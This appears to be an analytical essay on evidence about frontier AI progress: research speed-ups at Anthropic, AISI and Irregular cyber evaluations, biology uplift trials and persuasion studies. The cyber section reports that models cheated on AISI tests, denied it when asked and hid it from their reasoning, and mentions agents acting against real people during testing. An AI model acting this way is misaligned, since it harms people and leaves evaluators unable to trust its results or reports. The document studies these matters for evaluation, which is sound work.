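"Productivity" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this definition, Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer who writes a particular script in a quarter of the time could honestly report "4x" without meaning it in this strict sense.

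In a May 2026 survey, METR asked about the value of people's work and got much lower figures. Respondents forecast a figure of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about past research on how badly people judge this. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, also from May, METR complained that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

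Past research includes METR's own randomised trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, so their estimate of AI's effect on completion time was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80).

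A trial like this is much better evidence than a poll because random assignment keeps the AI tasks from being systematically easier. But the developers were working on code they already knew, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. We can therefore infer little from the result about Anthropic's researchers today. It is still useful, mainly as a reason to be cautious about self-reports.

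METR tried to update the trial in 2026 and described the problems it ran into in a February post. Developers chose different tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks on which METR had barred AI, and one finished none of them. If the missing tasks are those where AI helps most, the trial understates the speed-up. Developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Time saved also isn't the same as value, because people with AI may take on tasks that weren't worth doing before.

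*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR believes developers have become more productive with AI, but that it can no longer measure the gain reliably with this design. Bowley doubts that anyone can run a good controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. The Decoder reports that METR would still find it extremely informative to run an experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. Until someone does, the best trial available covers old models, and the best data on new models lacks a control group.

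### Whether progress feeds on itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, this needn't lead to ever faster progress. Suppose AI gives research a first boost, the better models that result add a boost f times as large, the next models add one f² times the first, and so on. If f is below 1, the total is the first boost divided by 1 − f, which is about 1.43 times the first boost when f is 0.3 and ten times when f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

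Sceptics think the feedback is weak because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster researchers don't help much if they spend their time waiting for chips. METR also considered a marked acceleration surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

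Trends in public data also give the sceptics some support. Epoch AI fitted different curves to measures of capability, including a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper and is what strong feedback would produce. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate straight lines fitted best. Naam argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, and his later figures on the company's internal work support the same conclusion.

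Revenue growth has sped up, but this is poor evidence of feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year, and Anthropic's by a factor of ten. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company's own growth does.

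METR's November report only partly answers the sceptics. It is good evidence that progress on well-specified tasks can speed up despite diminishing returns, at least at one company. METR also saw no significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, it isn't confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

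A doubling would also look the same whether it came from a one-time gain or from the early stage of a loop. Only seeing the faster progress cause a further acceleration would tell them apart. The most direct hint of this is that METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, but outsiders can't examine those signs. Rodriguez writes that in a strong loop, two years of progress would happen in one year, the next two years' worth in six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the time kept halving, infinitely many such steps would fit into two years, so something would have to interrupt the pattern, though nobody knows how soon.

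The report also does not refute Naam, whose figures concern another company and messier work. The AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. This might overstate the practical gain, but it could also understate it. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that progress in maths scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

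### A pace of progress as a threshold

Companies usually set capability thresholds for dangerous skills, such as carrying out cyber attacks. Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of research, which it reaches when AI speeds up its work enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to be monitoring its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

The reason is that safety work takes calendar time. If testing and securing a model takes three months, a company that has doubled its pace will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in six. METR warns that extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly. Its May review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it, so a threshold set at full automation could be triggered too late.

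But a speed-up is much harder to measure than a skill. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that it had already passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

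A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. A change in slope also takes months of results to confirm, so a company that waits for certainty will have been past the threshold for some time. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

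Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the line, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do.

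## Cyber tests against human skill levels and simulated networks

Outsiders can test a model's hacking skill directly, whereas they can hardly measure a company's pace of research. Cyber attack is probably the dangerous capability with the best public trend data, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked and AISI has run such tests since 2023. AISI gives models separate tasks, sorted by how much experience a person would need to do them. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

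### Tasks sorted by human experience

The separate tasks cover skills such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the subset's four levels.

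| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, with little cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models succeeded on under 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they succeeded about half the time, according to AISI's Trends Report, so the odds of success had grown at least tenfold. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

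The apprentice and expert figures aren't directly comparable. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt for the lower levels and 50 million for the upper ones, and a bigger budget generally raises the score. There are also only eight expert tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

The definitions of the skill levels have changed slightly. The Trends Report defined an apprentice as having less than a year of experience, but the 2026 description gives one to three years. This does not affect the trend if the tasks stayed the same, but it does affect any claim that AI now matches a person with a given number of years of experience. Such claims are doubtful anyway, because each task isolates one skill, and a professional also has to decide what to look at and how to combine the results.

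### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses METR's approach to estimate a time horizon for cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, AISI had replaced estimated human completion times with measured ones for more than a third of the tasks.

AISI's newer estimates use an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Because the token limit is low and AISI's harness is deliberately simple, the horizons understate what the models can do. AISI accepts this so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

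In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year.

Part of this change may come from the choice of period. The Trends Report's series began in early 2023, when models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes. The February estimate covers only the time since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Leaving out a slow early period would shorten the doubling time even if the pace of progress had not changed in the last few months. But the February figure doesn't depend on one exceptional model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks over the same period, which is reassuringly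 close, though the two kinds of work overlap.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. By a rough calculation, if the horizon had grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and doubled every 4.7 months, it would have been about 40 minutes when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best cyber models of its time, so a projection from the best models would be higher than 40 minutes, but it would have to be twelve times as high to reach eight hours.

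AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. They came from different companies, so a peculiarity of one company's training is a less likely explanation for their results. But they appeared within weeks of each other, so they are close to a single point in time for fitting a slope.

Testing later models on these tasks can't settle the question. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in every attempt at five of the six long tasks, and at the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can barely distinguish a model that can handle two days' work from one that can handle a week's. Few of the human times for the six tasks were measured, and a larger sample might include long tasks that models find much harder. The evidence for rapid growth up to February is fairly good, but the size of the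 jump in April is unknown.

### Attacks with many steps

A real attacker has to get through a series of obstacles, and failing at any one can end the attempt. Early results on tests that simulate this were poor. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine flags in one cyber range. Models increasingly found the first flag but rarely found the second or third.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

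Completion rates are hard to interpret because the range has so many steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting through each step. With a 90% chance per step, it would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time. It would need 96.3% per step to complete the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and 98.4% to do so in 6 of 10. A small gain in reliability can double the completion rate, while a large gain from a lower starting point may leave it near zero. The real steps vary in difficulty, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show why it helps to look at the average number of steps completed as well.

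| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The July figures come from a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026). By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it once in ten attempts.

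With only ten attempts each, the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview would be weak evidence by itself. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, a split at least as uneven as three and six would happen by chance more than a third of the time. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment, make the improvement more convincing. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

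The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI notes that it can't tell from the number of steps completed whether a model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. General progress in planning might fix the second weakness without any special training in hacking.

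Both versions had the same name, so a chart that plots models by release date would miss this gain or misdate it.

### Zero Energy

"The Last Ones" has a route through the network that its designers planted, so AISI knows in advance that a solution exists. A model that searches long enough can find it. AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", has much stronger security and no planted route. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

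The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no hints about how to do it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

A single range can't show how large the improvement was, even though the results went from no successes to all successes. All three results would be the same whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded and GPT-6 Astra barely did, or the gap between them was huge. An easier range with some of the same defences would have been more useful for comparing them.

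Time and cost do distinguish the two successful models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a sensible way to keep measuring progress after success rates reach 100%. (The "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) presumably refers to its fastest run.)

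The models also worked in ways AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. They carried out original security research, tested their ideas with experiments and built their own tools. I think this matters more than the completion rate to anyone who assumed models could only repeat attacks from their training data.

 

AISI had spent five months on the range, and these models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute wrote that there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April will slow. That may be right, but a test that models pass on its first use gives little evidence about whether the acceleration will continue or slow.

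Cheating and a change in test rules also complicate comparisons over time. AISI found that models cheated in its cyber tests, didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning, so some older successes may be less impressive than they look. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in which agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it now restricts agents' internet access more tightly. Agents had that access because a real attacker would, so the tighter limits may lower some scores relative to earlier ones.

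### What defenders would change

None of these ranges had people defending the network. A company's security team watches for suspicious activity and can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password during an attack. On "The Last Ones", a model could set off any number of alarms without consequences. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no security team or AI responded to incidents. A median run of 15 hours, or 43 for the older Astra, would give a competent team a lot of time to notice the attack.

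Help Net Security lists further reasons for caution about Zero Energy. AISI switched off a Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

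Real networks may be easier to attack in other ways, because they have old equipment and careless users, and Zero Energy had neither. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, who could correct them when they got stuck.

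Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos describes a simpler objection from sceptics, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. The two models were also about equal in AISI's first results on "The Last Ones". But the objection is mainly about harm, which also depends on safeguards that public versions have and AISI's test versions lack, and on how quickly criminals use a new tool, which may take months. The lack of a catastrophe is good evidence against the most alarming predictions for the first weeks after a release, but little evidence about whether the models improved.

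AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Until it does, its results are best read as applying to the many organisations that wouldn't notice an intruder.

### Tests on real software

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested models on real products instead of a simulated company. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives the model a current piece of software or hardware, with no planted flaw, and a security goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

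| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score outside the elite group was on the easy ones. Irregular's difficulty predictions evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. The total score is still useful because both models took the same challenges. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.5 between them. Both models failed every elite challenge, which suggests that the top category, at least, is harder.

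Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. One of its successful attacks was on part of a web browser, but this was easier than a full break-in because Irregular had turned off an important layer of the browser's protection. None of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.

This result and AISI's can both be right, because the two organisations use "hardened" for different things. AISI applied it to a company network with good security controls, some of which were missing or out of date, while Irregular applied it to individual products at their full level of protection. An attacker can often get into a network without defeating its best-protected product.

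Irregular's smaller test scored skills separately, including evasion, which is presumably what a model would need most against a security team. Astra averaged 100% on attacking simulated networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evasion score barely changed, at 52% compared with 51% for the older model. The test had only 22 tasks in total, so the lack of progress on evasion could be an accident of which tasks were selected.

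For comparison, a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI from before Astra used ExploitBench, a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model already knows about each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. On average, the best models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choice, on 20 of the 41 flaws. ExploitBench measures a narrower skill than FrontierCyber because it doesn't test finding unknown flaws, which is often the hard part.

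### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

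The "Critical" level is far more demanding. Given suitable tools, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Alternatively, it must be able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because the company could lose control of it or have it stolen before release.

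In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber security at launch. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without finding that the model had definitely reached that threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. In early September, it said that Astra met the Critical threshold. Both the August announcement and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, are the company's own accounts.

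The outside evidence fits the second definition of Critical better than the first. On Zero Energy, Astra had only a general goal and found its own way through a hardened network. However, the network was simulated and had no defenders, and AISI published the result three months after OpenAI's decision. Irregular's results fall short of the first definition, which requires success against many hardened systems in the real world. Astra found serious flaws in real products, but it solved no elite challenges and defeated no fully hardened target.

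OpenAI was probably right to apply the label anyway, since meeting either definition is enough and wrongly withholding it would do much more harm than wrongly applying it. But the dates of precautionary labels are a poor measure of how fast capabilities grew. OpenAI made the High and Critical decisions seven months apart, both under uncertainty, and the models may have crossed the actual thresholds earlier, later or, in the case of Critical, only in part.

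## Expert comparisons and trials with people in biology, chemistry and persuasion

Evaluators can use a computer to check whether a cyber attack on a test network worked, but they can't responsibly check whether a model's advice is good enough to make a biological weapon, so they use two substitutes. The first is to ask models and human experts the same questions and compare their scores. The second is to give people a safer task, let some of them use AI, and measure the uplift, meaning how much better or faster those people do it than the others. The models of 2025 look far more useful by the first method than by the second.

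### Models against experts

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts scored 38% on the biology set. Models scored about 40% lower than the experts in 2022 (about 23%) and passed them in early 2024. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts (about 61%).

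The experts scored 48% in chemistry, so a model can't beat them by as much as it can in biology. A perfect score would be 163% above the biology experts' score but only 108% above the chemistry experts' score. A model that scored 61% on both sets would be 60% better than the experts in biology and 27% better in chemistry, so a smaller lead in chemistry doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less chemistry than biology.

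AISI compared models with experts on troubleshooting questions, where they had to suggest why an experiment had gone wrong. The experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. In biology that is about 84% (1.9 times 44%), so the best models still missed about a sixth of the marks. A model that gave good advice 84% of the time would get through five separate problems without a mistake only about 42% of the time.

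Models have a larger relative lead over experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test with 322 troubleshooting questions, but their scores are lower. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. The top score is 177% higher than the experts' average, but a model with that score still gets about four in ten questions wrong. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, so the experts' low average isn't just due to questions outside their fields.

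Results on longer tasks are similar. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on work that combines biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed the experts. One older OpenAI model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a model refused, so it measures the models' abilities rather than how much the public versions will help a user.

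In late 2024, AISI found the first models that could write feasible laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions). But when it asked models to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, they could find the parts and still put them in the wrong order. All these comparisons measure a model working by itself, not how well a novice would do with its help. The novice has to know what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out the advice.

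### What novices can write with AI

AISI also compared protocols for a virology procedure written by non-experts using frontier models and by a group with only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The practical effect depends on how many people succeed without AI. If 5% do, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 20%. If 20% do, it rises to 54%, with an interval of 41% to 66%. Even the lower end is a large effect, though multiplying the odds by 4.7 increases the number of successes by a smaller factor.

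Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found similarly large gains in a February 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI still scored only 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half the score of the latest models without a human. Some of that gap may be because the novices had older models. But the gap also suggests that people often fail to get a model's best answer, or get it and don't trust it.

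### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of whether help from LLMs carries over to the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They had a goal for each task but no instructions.

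The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

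Nine successes are too few for a precise answer. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because success was rarer than that, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

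The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, as in AISI's writing study, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, and about 19 people in the AI group would have finished instead of the four who did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* makes the same point more cautiously and adds that the team deliberately made the conditions very hard for novices.

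Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. This is probably the trial's best single estimate, but the researchers added the analysis because so few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

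The benefit was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked in the last four tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a later step in a sequence has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early advantage can show up several times.

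### Why a good plan may not work

One explanation for the gap between writing and doing is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of measuring liquid with a pipette, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. If this is the main obstacle, improving written advice won't help much. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, presumably because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

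However, tacit knowledge doesn't explain the pattern of results very well. Growing cells depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, yet AI seemed to help most with this task. It helped less with assembling DNA, where people needed the right sequences and materials and the models often got them wrong. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to ask for the wrong ones.

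The chat transcripts support this second explanation. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, and at the think-tank RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice could lose a week to a mistake that an expert might have noticed.

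Which explanation is right matters because better models can fix wrong advice much more easily than poor manual skill. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August, for the last few weeks. If wrong advice was the main problem, the result may already be badly out of date.

People may also get better at using the models. AISI says that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of AI use and success at growing cells. Neither result shows whether using the model more helps, because participants chose how much to use it. Determined people might ask more questions and also work harder, while people who are stuck might ask more because nothing is working.

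A real attempt would differ from the trial in other ways. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, whereas someone working in secret would have to find materials and set one up. The participants also never had to combine the tasks into one process. But they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

### Trials with newer models

There is much less evidence from people using the models of 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to recreate a dangerous virus. Some used the company's new model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3. Reflection checked the plans for 14 necessary elements, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

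Reflection says that, because the sample was small and included a large outlier, it can only conclude that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because a small sample with an outlier leaves the size of any effect uncertain and doesn't show that there is none. Comparing two models also can't show by itself how much either adds to an internet search.

Earlier laboratory studies don't supply the missing evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly compared a group using AI and the internet with a group using the internet alone, but it was only a small pilot.

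The most useful next study would probably repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, more people and somewhat easier tasks, so that more than a handful of participants finish. Reflection says it has begun work on laboratory trials for more capable models. More public money may also become available for this kind of research. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Studies of those companies' own models will need some independence from that funding.

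### Thresholds under uncertainty

Companies have to decide on safeguards before they have such evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help requires much less evidence than showing that the models do help. Hong and colleagues' result came later and doesn't contradict the companies' decision, since its interval includes a success rate more than twice as high with AI as without it.

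Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do far more damage than known ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These findings are compatible because a model can save a capable group a lot of time without enabling it to create a novel weapon.

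The trials with novices are mainly relevant to CB-1. A team of experts already has the practical skills the novices lacked and can spot a wrong answer, so it might get much more out of the same model. But it also needs less basic advice, so the net effect is unclear. A weak result for novices is therefore not very reassuring about CB-2.

Precaution makes sense here, as it did with OpenAI's cyber levels. Unnecessary safeguards will block some legitimate biology questions, but a missed threshold could contribute to mass deaths. Again, the dates of these precautionary decisions don't reliably indicate when models gained the ability.

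### What makes a model persuasive

Persuasion is much easier to test on people. Changing a volunteer's mind about housing policy does little harm and takes about ten minutes, so researchers can run trials with thousands of participants instead of dozens.

AISI's main study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and that of a control group.

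Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small. According to the preprint, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 points, more than a hundredfold increase in compute would add, because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. AISI says in its Trends Report that persuasiveness increases with scale for both open and proprietary models. The evidence for proprietary models is weak, because the estimate was 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

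The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restrictions on the largest models therefore wouldn't prevent someone with modest resources from building a persuasive chatbot.

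Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point. Telling models to use facts and evidence had a larger effect. With that instruction, the models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Across all the conversations, an automated check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive combinations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to rely on facts, and in 78% with other instructions. The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that tries to produce 25 claims in a short conversation may run out of accurate ones.

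### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments compared models with each other. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added human opponents, who could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and chose the issues themselves.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
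|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average rose by one point, which could easily be chance. (The last row compares them only with the AI in that second experiment. On the same basis, the AI's lead before the coaching was 6.0 points.) No individual had an estimated effect as high as the AI average.

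The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that its arguments were no better than a good debater's, word for word.

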